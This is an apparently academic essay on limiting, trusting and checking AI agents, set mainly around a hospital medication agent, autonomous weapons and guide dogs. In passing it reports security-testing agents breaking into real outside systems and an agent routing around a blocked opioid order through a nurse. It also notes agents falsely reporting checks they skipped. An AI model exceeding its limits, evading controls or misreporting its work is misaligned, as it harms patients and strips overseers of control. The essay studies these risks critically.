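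The people an AI agent affects can have firm control over it or depend on it completely. A woman who has managed her own asthma for years will notice if the agent orders an unfamiliar inhaler, but a sedated man in intensive care can't check what it orders for him. Müller's approach would therefore let the agent order for the woman long before it let the agent order for the man, and she thinks nobody should use AI agents at all in some relationships of dependence. However, the most dependent patients may also have the most to gain. If a hospital requires a doctor to sign the agent's draft orders, a patient in pain on an understaffed ward at night may wait two hours for a signature.

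The same drug can also need different limits in different contexts, so a hospital can't apply one set of limits on every ward. After minor surgery, a low cap on morphine protects a patient who has never taken it. In a hospice, the same cap could leave a dying patient in agony, because people who have taken morphine for months need much more of it.

A hospital can use Müller's variables to decide when to be more careful, but not exactly what to forbid, and a safe maximum dose is hard to set. If the agent may order up to one gram of paracetamol at a time, it can place eight orders in a day and give the patient twice the usual daily maximum without exceeding the limit. The pharmacy can fix this by capping the daily total, but some drugs are dangerous only in combination. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding when taken with certain antibiotics, even if both doses are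 normal. A maximum dose also doesn't protect a diabetic patient if the agent fails to order insulin. Dose limits work best for drugs with mild side effects and few interactions, when somebody would soon notice a missing dose, so a hospital might start with laxatives and leave insulin until much later.

### When limits fail

Limiting an agent's tasks helps only if the agent stays within the limits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents taking part in security tests had broken into the real systems of other organisations, which was not part of their task. OpenAI reported further incidents in September. People had asked these agents to practise breaking into computers, so a medication agent is much less likely to do the same. But the limits failed even though the companies know far more about their agents than a hospital will know about its own.

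A hospital can tell an AI agent not to order opioids, or give it an account that cannot order them. The restricted account blocks such orders even if the agent ignores its instructions. But a capable agent trying to finish a job may find another way, perhaps by persuading a nurse to enter the order. The safety clamp on an infusion pump doesn't have this weakness, because the pump doesn't look for ways around it. The hospital therefore also has to monitor what the agent does, and clear limits make that easier. If the agent is never supposed to order opioids, staff should respond immediately to any sign that it is trying to, whatever explanation it gives.

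People can also undo a limit even when the system behaves normally. Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Susienka writes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that nobody intended COMPAS to be used alone, but that it frequently has been. The same could easily happen to an agent that is only allowed to draft orders for doctors to sign. If doctors sign whatever it drafts, the hospital has in effect let it place orders freely without deciding to.

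### Unsafe, or wrong even if safe

A hospital could relax its limits on AI agents as they improved. But some philosophers think that certain tasks should stay with people however good machines become. They have developed this argument furthest for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person selecting each one.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins distinguish this claim from worries about safety by imagining that the weapons work perfectly, so that the side with the just cause wins and as few people as possible die on either side. An objection that still applies in this case is about more than safety.

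Many familiar objections don't survive this test. A good enough autonomous weapon would avoid the mistakes critics fear, such as shooting a farmer it mistook for a fighter or a soldier who had already surrendered. Whether a weapon is good enough also depends on where an army uses it, which is Müller's point about context applied to war. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics treat reliability as a simple measure, when a system that can reliably identify a warship at sea may be hopeless in a crowded village. Similarly, in *Robots and respect*, Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against infantry in cities for the foreseeable future, but that none of the usual criticisms rules out narrow roles against particular kinds of target.

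The best-known complaint about COMPAS is also about safety in this sense. According to Susienka, it wrongly labelled black offenders as high risk more often than white offenders, and wrongly labelled white offenders as low risk more often than black offenders. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of the criticisms. If a later program made neither mistake, this complaint would disappear. Likewise, the complaint that a nursing robot lifts frail patients too roughly would disappear if someone built a gentler one.

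### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made the best-known argument that would survive the test. As Danaher explains in *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), they start from the premise that soldiers should be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Purves and his co-authors raise two objections to weapons that can't do this. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so nobody can program it into a machine. Like Véliz's objection about proxies, this is weaker against language models, and a machine that reliably judged well would presumably refute it.

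Their other objection applies even to a machine whose decisions are as good as a person's. Acting for a reason requires having beliefs and desires, or at least taking some fact to count in favour of the act. A weapon can do neither, so it can't kill for the right reasons. Anyone who decides to kill a person ought to do it for the right reasons, so there is a moral reason not to leave the decision to a weapon.

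Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support this with the examples of two soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and joins the army to kill its members, but he obeys the laws of war and shoots only people any other soldier could have shot. The other is a sociopath who obeys the same laws and feels nothing about killing. Most of us would rather not have either in the army, even though neither kills anyone he shouldn't. They think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

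They accept an awkward consequence of the argument, which is that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, while this one would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. They reply that the objection can be outweighed, and that sparing the children might well outweigh it. This seems right, but it means the argument can't show that a task must stay with people unless someone also shows that the machine isn't much safer.

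Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to invent the argument, admit that it can also favour machines, because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Young (2022) builds on this in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but some kill out of hatred or revenge. Young argues that it is better to send a weapon incapable of bad motives than troops who might have them, and that concern about motives would favour human soldiers only if they were ideal. Even then, sending machines might save soldiers' lives. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Strawser himself argued in 2010 that drones are justified in a just war because they spare soldiers unnecessary risk.

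The argument from right reasons is weaker for lethal force than it first appears, but it is stronger for sentencing. Suppose a judge gives a burglar the sentence he deserves, but only because she dislikes his accent. The burglar still has a legitimate complaint, because part of a judge's job is to tell him, on behalf of everyone else, why he deserves that sentence. A machine could write a flawless explanation, but on this argument the explanation would not be why it chose the sentence.

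A nurse's motives matter more in some tasks than in others. A patient who needs turning every few hours wants to avoid bedsores, and it hardly matters to him why the nurse or the machine turns him. If someone sits with him while he is dying, it matters a great deal whether she is there because she cares or because a timer went off. So the hospital has to decide task by task whether a machine can do a nurse's work.

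### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka makes a different argument, based on what people owe one another when the stakes are high. A judge has duties to a defendant, and a doctor has duties to a patient, because of the relationship between them. If an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that would save a woman's life, somebody should have made that decision about her in particular, knowing what it would mean for her, and should be willing to stand behind it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It is part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall named recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents.

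Susienka argues that a machine can't bear this weight because it isn't vulnerable as people are and can't recognise anyone as an equal. If a doctor merely reads out the machine's conclusion, nobody bears the weight, even if every expert would have reached the same one. Giving everyone the same machine judge wouldn't help either, since people would be treated equally without anyone recognising them.

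On this view, delegation also harms those who delegate. Judges who have to impose a harsh sentence and see the person who receives it have a reason to ask whether the law is too harsh. If a program applies the law for them, they may stop asking. This resembles the worry that a doctor who signs drafts for years may no longer notice a bad protocol, but Susienka is concerned with citizens as well as professionals, because people who hand over such decisions may stop feeling responsible for their society.

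Susienka overstates one part of the case, objecting that an AI system judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, and that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who tells a patient that an operation usually works is also relying on what happened to other people, and the patient would be foolish to ignore it. The patient can fairly demand that the doctor also look at how her own case differs, but this is a demand for better evidence, which a machine with access to her full history might meet.

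The central claim is more persuasive, though it sets a high standard for human decision-makers. A judge who decides forty cases in a morning may not bear the weight of any of them. If we compare machines with the judges we actually have, as Young compares weapons with actual soldiers, the loss may be smaller than Susienka suggests. A defendant from a group that the courts have long mistreated might prefer the machine. Susienka accepts that such a defendant may have good reason to, and that delegation may sometimes be the best option, but asks us to admit what we are giving up. Susienka proposes a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which ones.

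For the medication agent, this would set different limits from those based on safety. Susienka's argument gives no reason to keep a machine from ordering laxatives, or even insulin if it does so reliably. But it gives a strong reason to keep a doctor in charge of the decision to stop treating a dying patient, even though that decision may involve no difficult pharmacology. The agent could still gather the records and set out the options, as long as the doctor really makes the decision. Susienka doubts that approving a machine's recommendation would usually count as making the decision.

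Dignity is harder to apply to war, because there is often no relationship between the people who kill and the people they kill. Sparrow argues that using machines to decide who dies treats the enemy like vermin, since nobody acknowledges the target as a person. The usual reply is that crews who fire cruise missiles don't know who will die either, and most people accept them. Skerker and colleagues point out that a weapon that spared more civilians would show more respect in one way.

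They then try to rescue what is right in Sparrow's view. On their account, soldiers on both sides in effect give one another permission to attack and kill them, but they give it only to other moral agents. A soldier can't pass this permission to a robot, because the robot has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality, and so can't understand what a life is worth. This explains why a robot might be worse than a missile, which makes no choice at all. But the account depends on a disputed theory about what soldiers have agreed to, and it is least plausible for conscripts, who may have agreed to nothing. Skerker and colleagues say they are mainly trying to explain why people find killer robots grotesque, and don't expect to convince sceptics.

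Hospital staff can ask a patient whether she minds an AI system adjusting her painkillers, and she can say no. A defendant could have the same choice about the use of AI in his case. An enemy soldier can't be given that choice, which may be the best reason to set stricter limits on AI in weapons.

### Teaching a machine to refuse

Someone who bears responsibility for a decision can also refuse to carry it out. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a nurse whose chief physician orders her to medicate an unwilling patient. She knows the patient can do without the drug, so she refuses out of respect for his wishes. The article raises the question of whether it would matter if the nurse were a robot. If refusing requires a conscience, then any job in which someone may have to refuse would need a moral agent, including most jobs in a hospital.

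Guide dogs suggest that even a limited task can require more than obedience. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* describes how American trainers in the 1930s had to depart from the methods used for protection dogs, which demanded complete obedience, because a guide dog had to ignore a command that would lead it and its owner into danger. The Seeing Eye, a guide-dog school, called this "intelligent disobedience", and people believed it depended on the dog's affection for its owner.

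Guide dogs clearly handle traffic well much of the time. *She's a dog at the end of the day* quotes an owner who twice told her dog to go forward, and it refused both times because a car was indicating. When researchers asked owners for an example of pleasing behaviour, they mentioned their dogs' conduct around traffic more than anything else. But some dogs were unpredictable around traffic, which their owners attributed to fear, distraction or being close to home.

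Engineers would like machines to do the same. Mirsky describes five steps a machine has to go through, and a common prescribing error illustrates them. People with arthritis usually take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them. Suppose a tired doctor tells the medication agent to order it daily.

1. The agent has a standing goal, which is to keep the patient safe.
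2. It works out what the doctor wants at the moment, which is to treat the patient's arthritis.
3. It works out how she means to do it, which is with a tablet every day.
4. It checks this plan against both goals and finds that a daily tablet could kill the patient, which would be a poor way to treat her arthritis.
5. It decides what to do about the conflict. It could ask whether the doctor meant weekly, offer a corrected draft, or refuse to pass on the order.

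An agent could do all of this without a conscience, and it might well catch the error more often than a nurse at the end of a night shift. Trained refusal is a good substitute for a conscience when pharmacists know about a danger and can describe it, and hospitals should use it in those cases.

Even here, a refusal by the agent is riskier than a refusal by the dog. A guide dog refuses mostly by standing still on the pavement, which is nearly always safe. An agent that refuses to order adrenaline for someone with a severe allergic reaction may kill the patient. The agent will also refuse some safe orders. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 orders are dangerous, and the agent refuses 9 of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It will then refuse about 109 orders, only 9 of them dangerous. Doctors who find that eleven out of twelve refusals are mistaken will soon override them without reading the explanation.

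Mirsky also describes a bolder kind of disobedience, in which a machine breaks the limits people have set for it, such as a warehouse robot breaking through its fence to get explosives away from a fire. A hospital should be very wary of training an agent this way, even though the robot's action is easy to approve of. An agent that may exceed its limits whenever its goals seem important enough is hard to tell apart from one that has stopped respecting them, and the disclosures of 2026 show that such agents can do harm. It is much safer to let the agent decline to act than to let it act without permission, but it will then sometimes stand by when a person would have broken the rules and saved somebody.

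### Wrong orders and unforeseen dangers

A guide dog will refuse to lead its owner into traffic, but it will lead him to a bank he plans to rob, because it can recognise danger but no other reason to refuse an order. The nurse in the example refuses an order that is probably safe for the patient because the patient has said no. Trainers can't teach a dog to do that. The evidence on moral competence suggests that developers can train a language model to recognise many such cases, but that its verdict may change with the wording of the request. For example, a manager who wants a noisy patient sedated could describe him as agitated and at risk of a fall.

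Somebody also has to be able to overrule the machine when it is mistaken. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross on a green light while a driver is running the red. The paper assumes that a machine able to refuse needs to understand that it has received a command, and needs a chain of command through which the user can override its objection. An override is sensible for a robot that keeps detecting dangers that aren't there, but if the person who gave a bad order can also override the refusal, the refusal only delays the order.

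Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, suggests that we should excuse an advanced machine that has to carry out an order after objecting, explaining itself and proposing an alternative, because it would be like a person acting under coercion. In a hospital, excusing the machine may be fair to it but does not protect the patient. A nurse who has lost the argument with a doctor can still refuse to give the injection, tell the family or call the hospital's lawyers. Giving a machine all of these options would be unwise. The hospital can get some of the same protection by sending each of the machine's refusals to a second person, such as the pharmacist on duty, so that nobody can override an objection to their own order.

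The hardest cases are those that nobody foresaw in training. *See Spot Guide* (2024), which compares a four-legged robot with a guide dog, notes that intelligent disobedience in unexpected situations would be difficult to train in a robot. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the problem as a mathematical game between a leader who gives commands and a follower who knows more about the hazards. The follower learns to prevent harm even when there is no safe way to reach the goal. But the paper acknowledges that on a real street the safe and harmful actions keep changing, and that real AI systems make mistakes. The result is reassuring about whether a machine will refuse a command it knows to be dangerous, but much less so about whether it will recognize the danger.

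Giving the agent a general goal such as keeping the patient safe, as Mirsky proposes, should help more than giving it a list of forbidden orders, because a goal can apply to dangers that aren't on the list. But the agent still has to detect those dangers. Suppose a factory contaminates a batch of saline, and three patients on the ward develop a fever within an hour of starting a drip. No rule covers this, and every order is correct. A nurse who is worried about her patients may notice that the bags came from the same box and stop the drips before she can say exactly what is wrong. The medication agent might detect the pattern sooner if it reads the records of every ward, or it might never detect it because nobody recorded which box the bags came from. The hospital can't know in advance which will happen, so it should make sure the nurse can still stop a drip without the agent's approval.

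## Trust and reliance

Limiting the medication agent's tasks doesn't settle how closely doctors and nurses should check what it does within those limits. A doctor gains nothing from the agent's drafts if she works out every order herself, but if she signs whatever it drafts, she will eventually sign something dangerous. Companies and regulators often describe the goal as "trustworthy AI", and the European Union has official guidelines for building it. Many philosophers think the term is confused, because people can rely on a machine but can't trust it. If they are right, a hospital needs to know whether patients lose any protection when staff rely on something they cannot trust.

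### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will do a certain thing, as a sailor relies on the tide to rise or a patient relies on an infusion pump to keep to its rate. Trust seems to involve more. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen illustrates the difference with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the door at five to twelve every day, and starts to use this as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague stays at home one day, the lecturer may be late but has no grounds for complaint. The lecturer would feel betrayed, however, if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't.

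Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986, and most philosophers have since treated trust as reliance plus what Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call an "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what this factor is. Baier thought it was the other person's good will. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any good will from her. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will but doesn't trust the victim. For Karen Jones, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone is to take them to have made a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. Holton connected trust with Strawson's participant attitude, so that trusting people means being ready to feel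 betrayed if they let us down.

Being trusted is also different from being trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her. The same can happen with machines. Everett, Claessens and colleagues stress in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but can't program people to trust it, because people form impressions from whatever cues they have. A hospital that simply tried to increase its doctors' trust in the medication agent could therefore make its patients less safe.

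### Ryan's argument

Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. As Durán and Pozzi explain, he considers three kinds of account:

- **Affective accounts** require the trusted party to act out of good will. An AI system has no feelings towards anyone, so it can't meet this condition.
- **Normative accounts** require the trusted party to be under an obligation and to deserve blame for failing to meet it. An AI system isn't morally responsible for anything, so it can't meet this condition either.
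- **Rational accounts** require only that the person who trusts has calculated that the other party will probably perform. An AI system can meet this condition, but Ryan thinks the result is just reliance, because its failure would disappoint us without betraying us.

If present AI systems lack moral agency, Ryan is probably right about the affective and normative accounts of trust. In the rest of his argument, he assumes that there is no other kind of trust, which several philosophers deny.

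It is also unclear what these accounts of trust imply for safety. On Baier's account, a blind woman can perhaps trust her guide dog, because it seems fond of her. On Hawley's account she can't, because the dog has made no commitment. On Jones's account, it depends on whether a dog can treat being counted on as a reason to act, which is hard to establish. To cross the road safely, she needs to know whether the dog stops at kerbs, what distracts it and whether it is well today, but not which philosopher is right. Similarly, the hospital probably doesn't need to settle whether it can trust the medication agent, and Ryan's conclusion could be true without making the agent any more dangerous.

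Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI obscures the responsibility of the companies that make it, much as Véliz worries about blaming algorithms. Ryan's concern is who is accountable for failures, not how often they happen.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen describes a kind of trust that consists of relying on something while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, because she has to put her weight somewhere, but she doesn't trust it, so she tests it before each step. On a pavement, she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. This kind of trust doesn't require anything of the other party's mind, so a climber can trust a rope and anyone can trust an online calendar.

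Nguyen thinks objects can even betray us. When we stop questioning something, we make it part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like the failure of our own memory or hands. Nguyen does not claim that a rope deserves moral criticism, or that this unquestioning trust is the only kind. People can also trust one another in the ways Baier and Hawley describe.

This account fits the guide dog well. In her first week with the dog, an owner may feel for every kerb with her foot. A year later she can plan dinner on the way home, because she has stopped asking whether the dog will stop. She may still distrust it near traffic and listen hard for cars while relying on it there. The account also explains how trusting the dog helps her, since it frees her attention for other things. A doctor gains the same from the medication agent, since most of the time it saves her is time she doesn't spend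 checking.

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue that trust, in the sense of no longer paying attention to what a system does, is the wrong attitude to take toward AI. Nobody who makes decisions about deploying or regulating an AI system, they argue, has a right to ignore what it does. They would be happy for most people to stop thinking about the system of regulation, which would be trust in an institution rather than in a machine.

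The objection is right about the hospital's safety officer but less convincing for everyone else. A climber halfway up a cliff is safer if she isn't worrying about her rope, provided someone inspected it that morning. An unquestioning attitude can be safe for one person if somebody else asks the questions at another time. The doctor could reasonably stop questioning routine drafts if the pharmacy tested them every week, but not if the pharmacy had stopped testing them because it assumed she was reading them.

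Some philosophers defend talk of trusting machines because it also allows people to distrust them. If only agents can be trusted or distrusted, a doctor's only choice is whether to rely on a machine, and she loses that choice if her hospital requires her to use it. She can still watch it closely and tell her managers that she distrusts it, and the anger that word expresses may be useful against a large company. The opposing worry is that calling a machine trustworthy suggests good will it doesn't have, and that companies will exploit this. Nobody knows which effect is larger. But people can be suspicious of a machine without supposing that it could betray them, so they might keep most of the benefit of distrust even if they stopped calling machines trustworthy.

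### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, keep the idea that a trustworthy thing meets its obligations but don't require it to understand them. In their view, an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations its function gives it. A function can come from what the designers intended or from history. People keep making knives because earlier knives cut well, so a knife ought to cut, and a blunt one is a bad knife even if someone made it blunt on purpose.

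A guide dog also passes this test easily. People breed and train guide dogs because earlier ones kept their owners safe, so a dog that walks its owner into a lamp post fails to do something it ought to do, whether or not it is fond of her. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, grants that the account works well for an AI system that diagnoses cancer, whose function is to represent something correctly, but doubts that it extends easily to systems with other kinds of function. The medication agent would be a mixed case, because it has to both read the patient's condition correctly and act on it.

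A more serious problem is that a system's function can be bad for the people who have to trust it. The software that chooses the next video on a website exists to keep people watching. It does this very reliably, sometimes by showing them more and more extreme material, and it seems to count as trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account. A drug dog might keep its job because it alerted whenever its handler wanted to search a car, but drivers would have no reason to trust it. If a hospital bought the medication agent to cut its drug bill, an agent that always chose the cheapest drug would perform its function perfectly.

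One way to repair the account is to base a system's obligations on the role it fills in a social practice, not on what its makers or buyers wanted. A diagnosis is supposed to help a patient understand her illness and decide about treatment. A diagnostic system doesn't have to explain the illness to her, as long as her doctor can. But if doctors leave so much of the thinking to the system that they can no longer explain her illness, the system is failing in its role even when every diagnosis is correct. This version still doesn't require the machine to have a conscience, and it is the most useful of these accounts for a hospital because it starts from what the patient needs. It assumes that the practice is good, which isn't true of every practice.

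### Performance trust and moral trust

Psychologists are more interested in what people mean when they say they trust a machine. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman distinguish performance trust, which is confidence that a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. Everett and colleagues point out that moral trust requires only that people treat the machine as a moral agent, which they often do, whether or not it is one. In one experiment they describe, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People also object to autonomous weapons largely because they consider them less moral than soldiers, even though such weapons might be more efficient.

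An owner may have both kinds of trust in her guide dog. Moral trust is fairly harmless here, because the dog can't tell her that it looked for cars when it didn't. The medication agent can report that it checked the allergy list when it didn't, and dishonesty about its own work was one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety therefore does depend on something like sincerity, but a hospital can treat honest reporting as part of performance and measure it by comparing the agent's reports with the computer's record of what it did. Those reports can be accurate even if the agent isn't capable of sincerity.

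### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers conclude that nobody needs morally trustworthy AI, because it is enough to build reliable systems and tell people how reliable they are. They argue that trust is useful because a person's good character can make up for the lack of a track record. For example, someone might let her partner cut her hair even though he has never cut anyone's, because she knows that he cares about her and will be careful. But a machine that developers have trained and tested on cases with known answers has a track record, so nobody has to rely on its character.

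They apply this to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child abuse and neglect to help staff decide whether to investigate. The staff need to know when the score is wrong. A second number showing how reliable the score is in each case would help with this, whereas giving the tool a conscience or the ability to report that fear had influenced its score would not. A risk score of 18 out of 20 should affect the decision more if its confidence score is 80 per cent than if it is 20 per cent. In experiments published in 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that such confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on a model.

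This is persuasive about conscience, but critics reply that reliability scores have limits. The test cases may be old, they may include too few patients of some kinds, and nobody may have tried to fool the system. Somebody also has to choose which score to report. Take again the agent that refuses 9 of the 10 dangerous orders in every 10,000 and 1 per cent of the rest. All of the following are true:

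- Its accuracy, the share of all orders that it handles correctly, is 99 per cent.
- Its recall, the share of dangerous orders that it refuses, is 90 per cent.
- Its precision, the share of its refusals that are justified, is about 8 per cent.
- Its F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), is about 0.15 out of 1.

An agent that never refused anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would protect nobody. A company could mislead the hospital even with a truthful description of either agent.

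The difficulty is greater for language models, because people use them for so many things. A model's score in a medical examination gives only a general idea of how well it will order insulin on a particular ward. The hospital can test it on insulin, but it can't test every request a doctor might make. The critics conclude that a little trust is still needed. We might trust engineers or regulators to choose the right scores, or even trust a morally sensitive machine if anyone could build one. Trusting the engineers and regulators makes sense. Trusting the machine is less promising, because good intentions don't prevent mistakes about doses, and it would be harder to test whether its moral sensitivity was real than to test its doses.

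Durán and Pozzi compare two ways to justify relying on a system. The first is transparency, or revealing how the system reaches its answers. This has clear value, but it can show how an answer was reached without showing that the answer is correct. For example, users might learn that a program classified a mole as a melanoma because it was asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres across, but the mole could still be harmless. The second is computational reliabilism, which treats the system as a black box and considers how well it performs in technical tests, how it draws on established science, and whether its results survive expert debate. For example, a system called BenevolentAI identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. After other researchers warned that the drug might raise the risk of herpes infections in some patients, the team became more cautious about recommending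 it for them.

Durán and Pozzi think this second approach has significant advantages, but they admit that people will rarely have all the relevant evidence and may give too much weight to the little they have. The approach also tolerates occasional failures, however serious. A system that diagnoses cancer still counts as reliable if it is nearly always right but misses one patient's tumour. A hospital that relies on such a system has to decide when to check for these errors.

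### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has drafted an order and the doctor can either sign it or check it against the patient's records. Let p be the chance that the order contains a harmful error, d the share of such errors that a check catches, L the average loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. A check saves p × d × L on average, so it is worth doing when

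p × d × L > c.

If a check catches 80 per cent of errors and costs £5 of the doctor's time, and an error costs £1,000, checking breaks even at an error rate of 5 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.625 per cent. For an agent with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, checking an order saves £4 on average and costs £5, so it seems the doctor should sign without checking.

But the average hides where the errors are. Suppose 4 per cent of orders are unusual, perhaps because the patient is a small child or has failing kidneys, and the agent gets 10 per cent of these wrong. Out of 10,000 orders, 400 are unusual and contain 40 errors, and the other 9,600 contain only 10. A check on an unusual order saves £80 on average, and a check on an ordinary one saves about 83 pence. The total costs of the three policies are:

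| Policy | Cost of checks | Loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | £0 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Check everything | £50,000 | £10,000 | £60,000 |
| Check unusual orders only | £2,000 | £18,000 | £20,000 |

The doctor should therefore check the unusual orders and sign the rest. Even a perfectly accurate average error rate would have led her to the wrong policy. Some errors kill people, so the loss can't really be a single sum of money, and a hospital would set it far higher for insulin than for laxatives. But the same reasoning applies whenever errors cluster in cases that staff can recognise.

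In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) treats trust as a property that every case of reliance has to some degree, rather than as something added to reliance. Other things being equal, the less someone monitors a system while relying on it, the more she trusts it. Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all rely on the system appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But Bob also reads its technical documents, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special display. He therefore relies on the system less efficiently than his colleagues do, and trusts it less.

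Trust depends on more than monitoring. Bob's hospital may require certain checks regardless of what he thinks of the system, but his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in it. Ferrario also wants people to base their reliance on what the system can do. A doctor who skips checks because she wants to go home may trust the system a lot, but not for a good reason.

This account seems acceptable for deciding how to use a machine, although critics will say that it leaves out betrayal, which is what made trust interesting. It lets a hospital measure trust by counting checks. It also describes a guide-dog owner quite well, since she feels for fewer kerbs as she gets to know the dog. In the example above, the doctor should trust the agent more with ordinary orders, where her trust should be high, than with unusual ones, where it should be low, so it makes little sense to ask how much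 she should trust it in general.

### Strange errors

Checking only the unusual orders works if the doctor can tell which orders are unusual, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that with AI she often can't. They call an error strange if it results from a feature of the input that people overlook or consider irrelevant, and would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. In a famous case, a program labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99 per cent confidence, after researchers made changes to the image that people could hardly see. Researchers have also collected unaltered photographs that lead to similarly wild mistakes. In medicine, a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses might mistake a brain tumour for meningitis because of a pattern in the scan that means nothing to a doctor.

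People can't foresee such errors because machines don't necessarily group things as people do. We might expect a child who misidentifies an elephant to call it a hippopotamus, since the two look somewhat alike to us. A machine's second-best guess could be almost anything. Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who imagines a man called Roger who is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After one such mistake, we would doubt whether Roger knew what cubes were, however good his score.

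In Rathkopf and Heinrichs's main example, an oncologist judges that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system judges that she isn't. The oncologist gets 950 out of 1,000 such judgements right, and the system gets 990. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the system's answer still isn't necessarily better justified, because the kinds of errors matter as well as the number.

They are right that a score isn't everything, but it still counts for a lot. If the two make their errors independently, the system is right in

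(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01),

or about 84 per cent, of their disagreements. Because the oncologist makes five times as many errors, the system's errors would have to be more than five times as harmful on average before patients were safer with the oncologist alone. But a 16 per cent chance that the system is wrong is also far more than enough to justify another check. Disagreement with a competent person may be one of the few visible signs of a strange error. To see it, though, the oncologist has to form her own opinion before she reads the system's.

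In the medication example, strange errors would remove the benefit of knowing where to look. Suppose the 400 orders that contain most of the errors look just like the rest. As far as the doctor can tell, every order has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so no single check seems worth making, and the hospital loses £50,000 instead of £20,000. If strange errors are also more harmful and raise the average loss to £2,000 per error, the break-even rate falls to about 0.31 per cent, and the doctor should check every order.

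People's mistakes are easier to foresee than machines'. A doctor knows that a tired colleague may misplace a decimal point or confuse two drugs with similar names, because she has nearly done it herself. Rathkopf and Heinrichs compare machines only with people, but dogs seem to lie in between. Owners can often tell what will distract a dog, such as food on the pavement, but few people would have predicted the false alerts to marker pens or the missed bag of explosives. However, a guide dog does only a few things, and people have had a very long time to learn how dogs go wrong.

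Rathkopf and Heinrichs base their argument mainly on programs that classify images, and it is less clear how far it applies to language models. These learn from human writing, so the similarities they detect may be closer to the ones people see. But most people would consider the changes of wording that reversed some models' decisions in moral dilemmas irrelevant, even if the decisions themselves weren't radically wrong. A hospital could reasonably expect some strange errors from the medication agent, but it couldn't use research on image classifiers to estimate how many.

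A confidence score doesn't solve the problem, because the program was 99 per cent confident about the gibbon. Humphreys suggests accepting a model only if its errors stay below a limit of strangeness, which scientists would set from people's judgements of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no amount of testing can prove that a model will never exceed the limit. They add that the rule might exclude an accurate model in favour of one that makes more mistakes of a familiar kind, when most patients would presumably prefer fewer mistakes. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think people will have to live with strange errors until someone has a general theory of what causes them.

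### How people adjust their reliance

The doctor also has to respond sensibly to what she knows about the agent, and people don't always do this with machines. Everett and colleagues report that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm once they see it make a mistake, especially on a task they consider easy. This can be reasonable. If Roger calls a cube a hippopotamus, we have learned something about him that his average score didn't reveal. But losing trust can also lead a doctor to abandon an agent that makes fewer harmful errors than she does, merely because one of its errors was ridiculous.

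People's stated trust in AI is also a poor guide to their behaviour. According to Everett and colleagues, many people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because it makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. Others say they don't trust it but use it anyway. In a study across several cultures, participants said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones, but they changed their own judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. A hospital that asked its doctors whether they trusted the medication agent might therefore learn little about whether they were relying on it too much.

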